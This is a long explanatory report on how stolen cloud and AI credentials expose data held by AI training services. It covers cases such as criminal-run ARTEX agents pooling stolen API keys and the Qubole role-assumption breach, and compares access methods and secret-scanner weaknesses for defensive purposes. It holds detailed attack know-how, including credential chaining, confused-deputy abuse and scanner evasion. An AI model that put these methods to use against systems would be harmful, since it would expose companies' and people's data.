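Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, observed that a thief who used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls gave up on well-defended systems and moved on to softer targets, according to CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*. METR, a small non-profit that tests AI models, was also a soft target. In March 2026 one of its researchers left a cloud machine on the public internet with a faulty login check. An intruder took METR's key to an AI model from the machine and used $600,000 of credit over three weeks, as ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports. The model's developer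 had given METR the credit for free. METR did not notice the theft because its experiments normally use large amounts of AI and the key had no spending limit.

Specialists make the same kinds of mistake. At Together AI, a coding agent put a credential in a public code repository, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*.

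The researcher HD Moore ran a more systematic test of companies that run AI models. Moore hid unique test credentials in nearly 2 million requests, each sent to a single provider, to see whether anyone would use them. Attackers used hundreds of the credentials, and the pattern pointed to break-ins at three or more hosting providers, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. Moore advises companies to run models themselves where they can, and otherwise to deal directly with a major provider rather than through intermediaries. That seems sensible, but the experiment had no comparison group of self-run systems, so it doesn't show whether Brightmoor would do better than the providers Moore tested.

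### When small systems also pay

The argument that attackers choose training services assumes that attacking a single customer takes too much effort to be worthwhile. AI agents may be making that assumption out of date.

ARTEX is a free program in which AI agents look for weaknesses in computer systems and exploit them. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security tests, and criminals were using it by August. Moses describes how, from 3 October to 5 November, agents running on ARTEX sent Amazon's decoy servers requests that contained the agents' working records. The largest campaign in those records was a search for AI keys. The agents looked for AI applications open to the internet, took the keys, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. They then used the pooled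 keys to run the AI for the next round of the search.

An attack on one customer with p = 0.1 and v = $500 is profitable on average once C falls below $50. An agent can make an attempt in minutes, and if it runs on stolen keys, the attacker doesn't pay for the computing. If the cost per target falls to $10, attacking a thousand customers separately would bring in an average profit of $40,000, compared with $30,000 from attacking the service in the original example. The income is also steadier, because the attack on the service fails nine times in ten, while some of the thousand small attacks will almost certainly succeed.

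Attacks on AI tools appear to be increasing. Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI tools in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*. Half of newly installed AI decoys now receive their first attack within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours two years ago. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets small groups with little expertise run many break-ins at once.

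Amazon's records are better evidence of what the agents attempted than of what they achieved. The records list hundreds of targets, but the thieves may not have broken into all of them, and Amazon could not verify every success the agents recorded. ARTEX has hundreds of altered copies, and McCarthy and Ramati attribute the attacks to many unrelated operators rather than a single campaign.

Cheaper attacks do not make a training service any safer, because the cost of attacking it, C, falls too. The ARTEX operators still looked for targets that held many credentials. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that they favoured gateways, programs that pass a company's requests to several AI providers and hold a key for each. They also told their agents to prioritise companies' working systems over hobby projects and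 to grade each stolen key by what it could open. A small company that runs its own gateway also keeps many credentials in one place, though fewer than a training service does.

Automation has weakened the claim that customers are safe because they are small. Running everything in-house helped customers avoid notice when attackers had to choose their targets by hand, but it gives much less protection now.

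### If the thieves only wanted model access

Most of the October intruders seem to have wanted AI keys. If so, thieves may target training services because they store these keys, rather than because they train models. Some of the places that store AI keys also hold training data. Fireworks blames criminals who wanted to resell model access.

This objection is probably right about attackers' motives. If cloud access keys make up most of what an attacker stands to gain, a service that stored none might no longer be worth attacking, and its customers' data would be safer. Encrypting the data but leaving the keys readable would deter thieves much less.

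Customers whose data is stolen, such as the drivers whose licences an intruder took from Uber's cloud environment, are no better off if the thief was looking for something else. Training data can also contain keys, as Cursor's agent traces did, so a thief who wants only model access still has a reason to copy the data and search it.

Some attackers do want the data and models for themselves. According to ITmedia's summary, Google's September report describes state spies and data-theft groups that target companies' own AI models, training data and prompts. These attackers may not need to make a profit. A government that wants one company's model decides for itself what that model is worth, so N hardly matters.

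### One customer's risk and everyone's

Even if a specialist training service is safer for each customer, a single breach can affect many customers at once. The table compares 1,000 customers on one service, which has a 2% chance of a breach in a year, with the same 1,000 on their own systems, each of which has a 5% chance. It assumes that a breach of the service reaches every customer and that the separate systems fail independently.

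| | One shared service | 1,000 separate systems |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given customer suffers a breach in a year | 2% | 5% |
| Average number of customers affected per year | 20 | 50 |
| What most years look like | Nobody affected | Between about 36 and 64 affected |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year | 2% | Practically zero |

A customer that cares only about its own data should choose the service, where the yearly chance of a breach is 2% rather than 5%. An insurer that covers all 1,000 customers might still prefer separate systems. They lead to more than twice as many breaches on average, but the insurer can plan for 50 claims a year and might not survive 1,000 at once.

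Real systems are less independent than assumed in the table, because companies that run their own machines often run the same software on them. In October an attacker inserted credential-stealing code into LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. Users downloaded the package about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Not every download means a victim, but a thousand companies with separate machines could have had their keys stolen on the same afternoon.

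A breach that hits many customers at once also does more damage to each of them. McCarthy and Ramati report that requests to Wiz's incident-response team tripled in the autumn, and other firms were similarly overloaded, so a company breached along with a thousand others may have to wait for help. It may also lose its supplier, as happened when Zeabur decided to shut down because of its October break-in. Zeabur's customers had to replace their keys and find a new host at the same time.

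## Long-lived keys, temporary credentials and delegated roles

The number of customers a thief can reach through one training service depends largely on how the service accesses their cloud accounts. Cloud providers accept requests from anywhere on the internet, and anyone who sends a valid credential can get whatever files it allows. A service can store a credential permanently, receive one for a single job, or request a new one each time it needs access.

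Suppose Brightmoor Parcels keeps its 40,000 support chats in an AWS storage bucket and wants the service to read them there. Brightmoor can arrange this in four ways.

### A stored key

Brightmoor creates a user in its AWS account, allows that user to read the bucket, and generates an access key, which consists of an identifier and a secret. It pastes both into the service's dashboard, and the service encrypts and saves them. When a job starts, a worker program decrypts the secret and uses it to sign each request for a file. AWS checks the signature and sends the file.

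A thief needs only the key, which might be in the service's database, in the worker's memory or wherever Brightmoor kept its own copy. The key works until someone revokes it, which can take years. In August 2026 Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for leaked credentials, retested 10,616 AWS keys that had become public in the previous four years. All of them had worked when the company first found them, and 88% still did, according to its *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026). The company could see the creation date of 2,903 keys, and half of these were more than five years old. Only 14% had a newer key alongside them, so most owners had apparently never started a rotation.

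Many of these keys probably belong to abandoned experiments. Among the accounts whose bills Truffle Security could read, the median had spent three cents in July. But 768 of the keys gave full control of a company's AWS account.

Old access keys are common. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which draws on data from thousands of the monitoring company's customers, found that 30% of AWS users with access keys had one more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023.

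### A signed link that expires

Brightmoor can instead keep the key to itself and send the service a link for downloading one file. Brightmoor's software creates the link by writing a request for the file, adding an expiry time and signing the result with the key.

Anyone who has the link can download the file until the link expires. A link made on AWS's website can last up to 12 hours, and one made with its programming tools can last up to seven days, according to AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*. The link stops working sooner if the credential used to sign it expires or if Brightmoor revokes that credential, so a thief with a one-hour credential can't get a week of access by signing a seven-day link. AWS's *Overview of presigned URLs* adds that the signer must still have permission to read the file when somebody uses the link.

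Signed links are awkward for large datasets. A dataset of 5,000 files needs 5,000 links, and Brightmoor has to make them last long enough to cover the time the job may wait in the queue. Links also leak easily, because programs often write the addresses they visit into their logs.

### A delegated role

With a delegated role, Brightmoor gives the training service access without sharing a secret. It creates the role in its own AWS account and attaches two sets of rules. One lists what the role can do, in this case read one bucket. The other, called the trust policy, lists who can assume the role, in this case the training service's AWS account.

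When a job starts, a program in the service's account sends AWS the name of Brightmoor's role. AWS checks the trust policy and returns a temporary credential, which typically expires after an hour. The worker uses this credential to read the bucket and requests another if the job needs more time.

A thief who copies the temporary credential can use it until it expires, but one who steals the credential that the service uses to request roles can keep getting new temporary credentials until the service revokes the stolen credential or Brightmoor changes the trust policy. The thief can also use the stolen credential to get temporary credentials for every other customer whose role trusts the service's account.

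AWS's *SEC03-BP09 Share resources securely with a third party* (2023) recommends that customers give outside companies access through roles instead of long-term keys.

### Workload identity federation

A service that uses a delegated role must still protect its own credential. In workload identity federation, the job authenticates with its own identity, so the service doesn't need to store a credential for the customer's cloud.

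The platform that runs the job includes an identity provider, which issues signed tokens to the programs running there. The job's token identifies it as, for example, a training job in Brightmoor's project. The job sends this token to AWS, which checks the signature, compares the details with the conditions Brightmoor has set, and returns a temporary credential. SANS, which trains security professionals, considers this method much harder to set up than a stored key but the most secure way to give one account access to another.

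A thief who copies the service's database won't find a key to Brightmoor's bucket. The token usually lasts minutes, and the credential that AWS returns in exchange usually lasts about an hour. But a thief who can get the platform to issue a token can reach the bucket without stealing anything from the database.

The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026) relays Google's account of an attack on a company that used GitHub, where programmers store code and run automated jobs. In August 2025, someone put credential-stealing code into nx, a package of programming tools, and the code took a GitHub token from one of the company's employees. A group that Google calls UNC6426 used the token to get the credentials of a GitHub service account, then used that account to obtain temporary AWS credentials through the company's federation.

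The role behind the federation could create other roles, so the group created one with full administrator rights. The group went from a stolen token to full control in under 72 hours, copied files from storage and shut down production machines and databases. It did not need a long-lived AWS key. The group would have had far less access if the original role had been unable to create other roles.

Federation is spreading unevenly across cloud providers. Datadog found that 54% of organisations that run automated jobs on GitHub now use only federation to reach AWS, up from 37% in 2024. The figure is 22% for Google's cloud and 5% for Microsoft's.

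### The confused deputy and the external ID

Delegated roles create a problem even if nobody breaks into the service. A rival delivery company, Halden Freight, might use the same service. The name of an AWS role is not secret. It contains the customer's account number and a label, and many services tell all their customers to use the same label. Halden starts a training job and enters Brightmoor's role as if it were its own. The service requests that role from AWS, which grants it because Brightmoor's trust policy allows the service. The service then loads Brightmoor's chats into Halden's job.

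This is the confused deputy problem. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* defines it as a case where someone without permission to do something gets a more privileged party to do it. Here the deputy is the service, which has permission to act for both companies. Halden has tricked it into using Brightmoor's permission on Halden's behalf.

The usual answer is an external ID, which is unique to each customer and which the service includes in every request it makes for that customer. Brightmoor's trust policy accepts only requests with Brightmoor's ID. If Halden gives the service Brightmoor's role, the service still sends Halden's ID, and AWS refuses the request. The service has to assign the IDs itself, because a customer who could choose an ID could choose Brightmoor's.

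Each customer has to remember to switch this check on, so AWS advises services to test whether they can assume a new customer's role without the right ID. If a service can, AWS advises it not to save the role until the customer has fixed the trust policy.

Panther, a security monitoring company, points out that external IDs only have to be unique, not secret. Its customers can instead use the number of the AWS account that Panther uses for them, which serves the same purpose.

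An external ID shows AWS which customer the service is working for, but does not prove that the service itself is making the request. The service must send the ID automatically whenever a job starts, so it must store the ID where its programs can read it, probably next to the name of the role. An intruder who gains access to that storage or takes over one of those programs also gets the ID.

### Qubole, October 2026

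Qubole runs data analysis and machine-learning jobs in its customers' AWS accounts. It had the kind of access that a training service gets through a delegated role, although it is not primarily a training service. In October 2026, an intruder used that access to copy data from many of its current and former customers.

*Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) dates the first activity to 14 October. The intruder used credentials for a user in Qubole's own AWS account to request roles in customers' accounts, connecting through a commercial VPN that hid the intruder's real address. From the next day, most of the activity came from a rented server. On 18 October the intruder started using a second Qubole user and took on roles at several companies in quick succession. The activity ended on 26 October.

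Every request included an external ID, and every one succeeded. The intruder evidently had the correct IDs and was not guessing.

Sentra's *Inside the Qubole Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes what happened inside the accounts. Sentra, a data security company, noticed the campaign first and reported it to Wiz. The intruder began with one low-value role, explored, and copied thousands of customer profile files. Within minutes, the intruder had assumed every role that trusted Qubole, taking about a second for each. Downloads then ran in the background for days, and finally the intruder took backups of production databases.

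Sentra put the number of affected organisations at "more than a dozen" in one place and "dozens" in another, and Wiz gave no total. Playtech's *Hackerii au furat date de la zeci de companii* (2026) reports, citing Sentra, that the intruder took millions of files from a single customer. The intruder doesn't seem to have been looking for anything in particular. Morrow and colleagues found that the downloads covered whatever each role could read, sometimes entire buckets.

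The intruder also read about 100 passwords and keys in seven minutes and tested some of those found along the way. They included AWS keys and credentials for Microsoft Entra ID and Okta, which companies use to sign in staff and programs. Any temporary credential would have stopped working when it expired, but some of the keys in those accounts may have had no expiry date.

#### Whether roles were better than keys

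These customers had largely followed the standard advice. Sentra found that they had used roles, as AWS recommends, with an external ID on every one. But many had stopped using Qubole and left the roles in place. Sentra's customers had not used their roles since the spring. In most of the accounts that Morrow and colleagues examined, the intruder's requests were the only ones from Qubole's account in October. Although temporary credentials expire automatically, the trust policy that lets a service request them remains in place until someone removes it.

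From 8 to 11 October, someone also got into a few customers' accounts using stored keys those customers had given Qubole, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Qubole : des accès cloud oubliés exposent les entreprises au vol de données* (2026). Wiz found no definite link between the two campaigns. It is impossible to say which method failed more often without knowing how many customers used each.

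Roles make it easier to cut off an intruder once somebody discovers the theft. Qubole could stop the intruder from making new requests to any customer by disabling two users. A stolen customer key works until that customer revokes it, so stopping the use of fifty stolen keys could require action from up to fifty companies. Even with roles, access does not end immediately, because temporary credentials that AWS has already issued keep working, as Le Monde Informatique notes.

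A more precise trust policy might have stopped part of the attack. Praetorian, a security testing company, suggests that customers trust only one named user in the vendor's account, because other powerful identities in that account could otherwise take on the role. This policy would probably have refused the first Qubole user, which Morrow and colleagues saw doing only the intruder's work. It would probably have accepted the second, because Qubole's normal traffic used it too. An AWS user normally signs in with a long-lived key, so a customer who follows Praetorian's advice still depends on the vendor to protect that key.

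Deleting unused roles would have done much more, and it costs nothing.

### What an expiry time can and cannot limit

An hour is a long time for a computer. At 100 MB per second, a thief with a one-hour credential can copy

100 MB × 3,600 seconds = 360,000 MB = 360 GB

If each of Brightmoor's 40,000 chats takes up 5 KB, the whole set is 200 MB, and the thief can copy it in two seconds. A 15-minute credential lasts long enough to copy it 450 times.

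Shortening the credential's lifetime further is difficult because the job also needs time to read the data. If the dataset has size D and the job reads it at speed s, the job needs access for D/s seconds. A thief who downloads at speed r can copy r × D/s in that time, which is the entire dataset if r is at least as large as s. The thief will often be faster, since a training job may read its data slowly while the GPUs work. The service can make the job renew its credential every few minutes, which limits how much of a very large dataset a thief can copy with one stolen credential, but a few minutes is still long enough to copy 200 MB of chats.

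A stolen credential can't be used to take data added after it expires. A thief who copied a stored key in October can use it in March to take the chats that Brightmoor has added since, but a one-hour credential would no longer work. Expiry also protects against thieves who find a credential in an old log or backup after it has expired.

**Scope.** Suppose Brightmoor's bucket holds 360 GB, and the training job needs only the 200 MB of chats. If the credential can read only those files, the thief gets 1/1,800 of the bucket, however long the credential lasts. According to Sentra, the roles at Qubole's customers could read nearly all the data the intruder went after. Such broad permissions have long been common. Security Magazine's *82% of companies give third parties access to all cloud data* describes earlier Wiz research in which a quarter of vendors asked by default for AWS's general read-only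 policy, which also gives access to many databases and message queues.

AWS lets a service request fewer permissions than a role allows, so the service could request access to only the files each job needs. But an intruder with the service's credentials can request everything the role allows. The customer therefore has to set any limit that will survive a break-in at the service in their own account, for example by creating a separate role for each dataset.

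Signed links limit access further, because the customer chooses each time which files to release and the service cannot reach any others. If Qubole had relied on them, the intruder would have found no valid links from former customers, and current customers would have lost only the files they had recently linked. No recorded attack tests this, though. A service that only needs to read training data could work on links alone, but Qubole could not have, because it also managed machines in its customers' accounts.

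If every job has its own credential, a thief who breaks into one job's machine can read only that job's data. If all of Brightmoor's jobs shared one credential, a break-in at even the least important job would expose the most sensitive dataset. Qubole's customers each had separate roles, but this did not protect them because the intruder could request credentials for all of those roles.

A customer can also refuse requests that carry valid credentials but come from outside an expected network. In the accounts Sentra examined, none of the activity came from Qubole's own network, so a rule that accepted requests only from Qubole's addresses would have blocked all of it, even with the right credentials and external IDs. This works only if the service publishes its addresses and keeps the list up to date.

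Datadog found that 55% of organisations on AWS now have some rule that limits access to trusted accounts or networks, up from 40% a year earlier. Rules that check only the account would not have stopped the Qubole intruder, because once somebody takes on a role, AWS treats their requests as coming from the account that owns the role, which was the customer's own. A network rule probably wouldn't stop an intruder who is on the service's own machines, as in the second Fireworks intrusion.

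### Keys that leak before anyone breaks in

Thieves can sometimes find a key on GitHub without attacking a training service. In 2025, Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy of Wiz searched GitHub for credentials from the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. They found working credentials from 65% of the companies, as SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) reports.

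Besides the companies' current public code, the researchers searched its history, deleted copies and the personal repositories of people who had worked on it. One company with 14 members and no public repositories had leaked credentials, while another with 60 public repositories had leaked none. Nearly half of the researchers' attempts to warn the companies got no reply.

Keys to Weights & Biases and Hugging Face were among the most common leaked keys the study found. Together AI's customers can enter keys to both services in a job's settings. Some of the leaked keys could have given access to private data or model weights, but the study counted only exposed keys, not actual thefts.

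Deleting a key from GitHub may not help, because other people copy public code. Truffle Security found more live AWS keys in public datasets on Hugging Face than in any other source, mostly because those datasets contain copies of code for training. Owners may also leave a key active after a warning. AWS had already identified 929 of the 7,590 active user keys in Truffle Security's sample as exposed and restricted what they could do, but their owners had not revoked them. At least 112 had been in that state for three years or more.

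The spread of AI has also created more long-lived keys. Datadog reports that nearly half of the organisations using Google's Gemini models through its cloud have long-lived keys for them. Microsoft creates such keys by default for its AI service, and 97% of the organisations that use the service keep that default. A customer may set up a delegated role for its bucket and still give the training service a permanent key to the model that scores answers during training.

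#### SSH keys at NVIDIA Brev

NVIDIA's Brev service sets up GPU machines in the cloud for developers and creates SSH keys for logging in to them remotely. An intruder had access to the platform from 4 to 20 October 2026 and may have obtained these keys, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*. NVIDIA replaced the keys and found no evidence of misuse. It has not disclosed how the intruder got in or whether the breach exposed customer data.

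An SSH key is long-lived and gives access to a whole machine, so it can be used to get around several of the protections for buckets. Someone logged in to a training machine may be able to use the machine's temporary credentials and get new ones as the old ones expire. Their requests would also come from the expected network location. Datadog describes a family of malware called Shai-Hulud that already steals temporary credentials from the internal address where a cloud machine picks them up.

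NVIDIA could replace the keys without waiting for its customers because Brev had created them. A training service that stores its customers' AWS keys can only ask each customer to revoke them.

### Controls and their limits

The controls below protect against different kinds of theft, so a customer needs several of them. Removing old permissions may be the least common, and it would have protected most of the Qubole accounts that Wiz examined.

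| Control | Theft it stops | Theft it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated role instead of a stored key | Copying customers' keys from the service's database and using them months later | Asking for roles with the service's own credentials, as at Qubole |
| External ID | Another customer entering Brightmoor's role as its own | Any theft by an intruder who has the service's records |
| Workload identity federation | Copying a stored credential, because the service has none | Access through an account or job for which the platform issues tokens, as in the GitHub case |
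| Signed link | Reading any file that the customer has not linked | Downloading a linked file before the link expires |
| Short expiry | Reusing an old credential from a log or backup; returning for new data | Copying 360 GB in an hour; asking for another credential |
| Narrow scope, set in the customer's account | Reading other files, databases and stored keys | Copying the data that the job needs |
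| Separate credential for each job | Using one job's credential to read another job's data | Theft by an intruder who can request credentials for every job |
| Limit on network location | Using a copied credential from the thief's own computer | Running a program on the service's machines |
| Trusting one named user at the service | Using other identities in the service's account | Using that user's stolen key |
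| Deleting roles and keys when a contract ends | Theft from former customers, who made up much of the Qubole case | Theft from current customers |
| Searching code for keys and revoking them | Using a key that somebody has published by mistake | Using a key copied from the service's own systems |

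## Customer data held for training, and the passwords hidden in it

A credential that can read only one dataset still gives a thief everything in that dataset, which is often more than the owner realises. Brightmoor's support chats start in a customer-service system, where each employee opens a few at a time and the system logs who opened what. To train a model, somebody exports all 40,000 chats into one file. That file has none of those controls, and it often remains in storage after training ends.

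Free text adds to the problem because private details can appear anywhere in it. Brightmoor can leave the address column out of a table of orders, but customers in a chat type whatever might get the parcel delivered, such as the code for the front door or the dates when the house will be empty.

Agent traces can reveal even more, because a coding agent reads files and runs commands, and the trace records the results. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes how a program can print a key, which then enters the text the model works from. Scanners built for source code do not check for this kind of leak. Users also paste keys in on purpose, because the agent needs them to do the job. Even a trace without keys can help an intruder. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) notes that traces show what a user is working on and which other systems trust that user's computer.

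### Which losses can be undone

Most personal data can't practically be changed after it is stolen. A driver may be able to get a new licence number but not a new date of birth, and Brightmoor's customers will not move house just because their addresses were stolen, so almost all the protection has to come before a theft.

Business secrets lose their value with time. If Brightmoor's chats mention a price rise planned for March, a competitor who sees them can use that information until March. A court might order the competitor not to act on it, but the competitor would still know about the plan.

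A live credential is the only one of these that its owner can cancel. Revoking a key disables every copy, including those nobody knows about. But a thief may use the key first, and if it opens a database of home addresses, revoking it afterwards can't undo the theft of those addresses.

Ordinary business records can contain keys and passwords, and attackers look for them. In 2025, attackers got into companies' customer records through Drift, a chat tool for sales websites. They exported the records and searched them for keys and passwords, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations*. In the same campaign, they gained access to one email inbox at the software company Elastic, which scanned the inbox and found potentially valid credentials in a small number of incoming emails.

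### How often text contains secrets

The best-known measurement is a scan of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many companies use to train language models. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned the December 2024 archive, which holds 2.67 billion pages in 400 terabytes. Twenty servers split the archive's 90,000 files into records and ran TruffleHog, Truffle Security's scanner, on each one. The scanner tried every suspected key on the service that issued it, and Leon counted only those that worked.

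Leon found 11,908 live secrets on 2.76 million pages, or about one in a thousand of those scanned. There were far more pages than secrets because 63% of the secrets appeared on more than one page. One key, for the service WalkScore, appeared 57,029 times. Despite the title, Leon scanned the public archive, not DeepSeek's own copy of its training data.

Truffle Security's *Scanning 7.6 petabytes of AI training data for secrets* describes a later, much larger scan, which found 221,303 different live credentials in 6,003 datasets hosted by Hugging Face. One of them gave access to 393 GB of personal data, which the company estimates covers about 3.7% of the world's population. Both scans found roughly 30 live credentials per terabyte, though this may be a coincidence, since the Common Crawl figure is for compressed data.

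These files are public, and GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* suggests that a customer's private data may contain more secrets. The company, which sells secret scanning, found that private code repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets. It also traced 28% of incidents to places outside code repositories, such as the workplace chat tool Slack, where people share keys when they are rushing to fix something.

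Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, examined traces from 230,935 sessions of a free tool for security testing with AI agents. In 1,059 sessions, or 0.46%, the user had pasted at least one credential into a prompt. In a second, partly overlapping count, 0.76% of sessions contained internal machine names, storage bucket names or similar details. One GitHub token appeared 1,023 times across three sessions by one user.

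Mayoral-Vilches did not test whether the credentials worked, so the share with working keys is probably lower. However, the count covers prompts and may miss keys that a program printed. Security testers are also unusual users, since they regularly handle other people's credentials but should understand better than most the risk of leaving a key in a log.

### How scanners find secrets, and what they miss

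Many keys have a recognisable format. GitHub's personal access tokens, for example, begin with "ghp_", so a scanner can search for those characters followed by a string of the right length. This works well for keys from large companies, but it can't find a password that somebody made up.

To catch keys without a known shape, scanners measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

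H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by character i. The string "parcelparcel" uses six letters equally often and scores log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6. A key of 32 different characters scores 5. Some passwords score lower than harmless strings. The password "Brightmoor2026!" scores about 3.5, while the identifier that version-control tools give each saved change, 40 random digits and letters from a to f, usually scores about 3.7. A threshold low enough to catch the password will therefore usually flag the identifier too.

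The scanner can then check whether a suspected key is live by trying to log in with it, as Leon did. A successful login leaves little doubt, but a key that fails may still be live, because it might belong to an internal system the scanner can't reach, or the scanner might not know which service to try. According to GitGuardian, a company that deals only with keys it can confirm automatically will miss 46% of the critical ones.

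Small details of the surrounding text can also defeat a pattern. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated keys that fitted each scanner's rules and placed them in different kinds of code. Mishra's own scanner caught at least 99.8% of them in ten kinds of surroundings but only 52% when the key ended in a hyphen. Its rules were written for keys that end where a word ends, and a hyphen does not count as part of a word. In one common token format, about one key in 64 ends in a hyphen. Some rules caught such a key but cut it short. If a scanner tested the shortened key, the test would fail and the scanner might dismiss the key.

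Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, accepted only certain characters after a key. When anything else followed, it missed every key of six of the nine types it could otherwise detect. TruffleHog did not have this weakness but recognised the fewest types, so Leon's count of live secrets, which relied on TruffleHog, is probably too low. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding-agent sessions, also used TruffleHog to remove credentials before release.

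Language models can help sort real keys from false alarms. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small model that scored 0.985 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed keys and false alarms. But pattern matching had picked out all 3,000 strings in the test, so the model could reject false alarms but could not find keys that the patterns had missed.

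#### A million traces

Suppose a training service holds 1,000,000 traces and 1% of them contain a live key. A scanner that finds 99% of those 10,000 traces would still miss 100. The assumed 1% is about twice the rate at which Mayoral-Vilches found pasted credentials of any kind.

A hundred leftover keys may be enough for an attacker. If each has a 1% chance of opening something important, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Cursor shared traces that contained only a small number of unredacted credentials, and those were enough to let an attacker into its business tools.

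A 99% success rate is also optimistic. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) tested nine scanners on 194 real credentials from one organisation's websites. The table applies the results to the 10,000 traces.

| Scanner | Share of credentials found | Traces left with a live key |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 99% | 100 |
| All nine scanners together | 86.1% | 1,390 |
| Best single scanner, built for live websites | 77.8% | 2,220 |
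| Best scanner of the kind built for source code | 36.6% | 6,340 |

These numbers are a rough guide at best, because they come from website code rather than agent traces and Gorijala developed one of the nine tools. The 27 credentials that every scanner missed are harder to dismiss, because they were found only when a person read the code.

False alarms limit how strict a scanner can be. If the scanner in the invented example also wrongly flags 1% of the 990,000 clean traces, it produces 9,900 false alarms alongside 9,900 real finds. Someone then has to check or delete every flagged trace. False alarms matter less to a thief who runs the same scanner over the stolen traces, because software can try every candidate and ignore those that fail.

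A scan is most useful when someone both removes the key from the trace and gets the owner to revoke it, because removing it protects only the copy that the company scanned.

#### Names and addresses

Personal data is harder to redact than keys because whether it should be removed depends on context. A phone number that is harmless in a public directory is sensitive in a medical record. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 documents, using a score that rewards removing sensitive text and penalises removing too much. The best models averaged 0.71 out of 1.

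On a smaller set of 48 documents, human volunteers did no better than the best models, scoring 0.77 against 0.81. The volunteers agreed with the researchers on 89.4% of the details that had to be removed, but on only 47.7% of those that depended on context. Brightmoor could therefore expect software to remove most phone numbers, but its own staff might disagree about whether to remove "my neighbour is away until Sunday".

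### Sending less

Nobody can steal from a training service what the customer never sent, which is why the theft at Cursor spared users in Privacy Mode.

Redacting data before it is uploaded is safer than redacting it on the server, where a thief could steal the raw version. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that simulated how individual programmers use coding agents, replaced credentials and identifying details on the participants' own computers. It uploaded only the parts of each session that the experiment needed and deleted the uploads afterwards.

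The customer also knows things the service does not, especially its own passwords. Willison (2026) released *scan-for-secrets 0.1*, a program that searches for a list of the user's keys, including versions that software has altered by adding backslashes or other formatting. This avoids guessing what a key looks like, but it finds only keys on the list. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* points users of one coding agent to a tool that removes known secrets, runs TruffleHog, has a language model review what is left, and uploads only the sessions that pass.

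Keeping API keys out of traces is better than redacting them afterwards. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests a design that keeps keys in a separate vault, outside the text that the model reads and writes. Traces from such a system contain no keys unless a user pastes one in.

Brightmoor can also replace each customer's name with a code, or pseudonym, and keep a list matching codes to names. This makes a stolen file harder to use, but the chats still contain whatever people typed, as Notion's unlabelled transcripts did. Using the same code for all of a customer's chats lets the model learn from their whole history, but if one chat reveals who C-2041 is, the thief can identify all of that customer's other chats.

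### Keeping data for less time

The longer a company keeps customer data, the more of it is at risk. If Brightmoor adds 2,000 chats a month and keeps each one for 20 months, a thief finds 40,000 chats, compared with 6,000 under a three-month limit.

Old chats are still worth stealing because owners leave many keys active. More than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

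Deleting the main copy of a dataset leaves its backups in place. If a service deletes a dataset after 30 days but keeps each nightly backup for 90, a copy made on the last night survives until day 120. Engineers rarely remove one customer's files from old backups because editing a backup risks damaging it, so they usually wait for it to expire. They can instead encrypt each customer's data with its own key and later destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. Neither method deletes a file that somebody exported to a laptop or removes what a model has already learned from the data.

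#### "Zero data retention"

Many AI companies promise zero data retention, which usually means that a service running a finished model does not store questions and answers after it replies. Training data has to be stored for longer, because a job reads it over hours or days, often several times. The promise may therefore not cover uploaded datasets, checkpoints and batch jobs. It may also not cover error logs, which can contain pieces of the text that caused the error.

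Fireworks shows how much a promise of zero retention can leave out. Its privacy policy included commitments on zero retention in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a log of changes to companies' policies. Two months later, intruders took datasets from the company. Fireworks could have fully kept its promise about live questions and still stored many other files that intruders could steal. For each kind of file, a customer needs to ask what the service stores, how long it keeps it, and which program deletes it.

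### Encryption under the customer's own key

Some services let the customer hold the master key that protects its stored data. The service encrypts Brightmoor's chats with a data key, then sends the data key to a key-management system in Brightmoor's cloud account. That system encrypts the data key with the master key, which never leaves the system. The service stores the encrypted chats and the encrypted data key together. To run a job, it sends the encrypted data key back to Brightmoor's system, which checks that the service has permission, decrypts the data key and returns it. The service then uses the data key to decrypt the chats.

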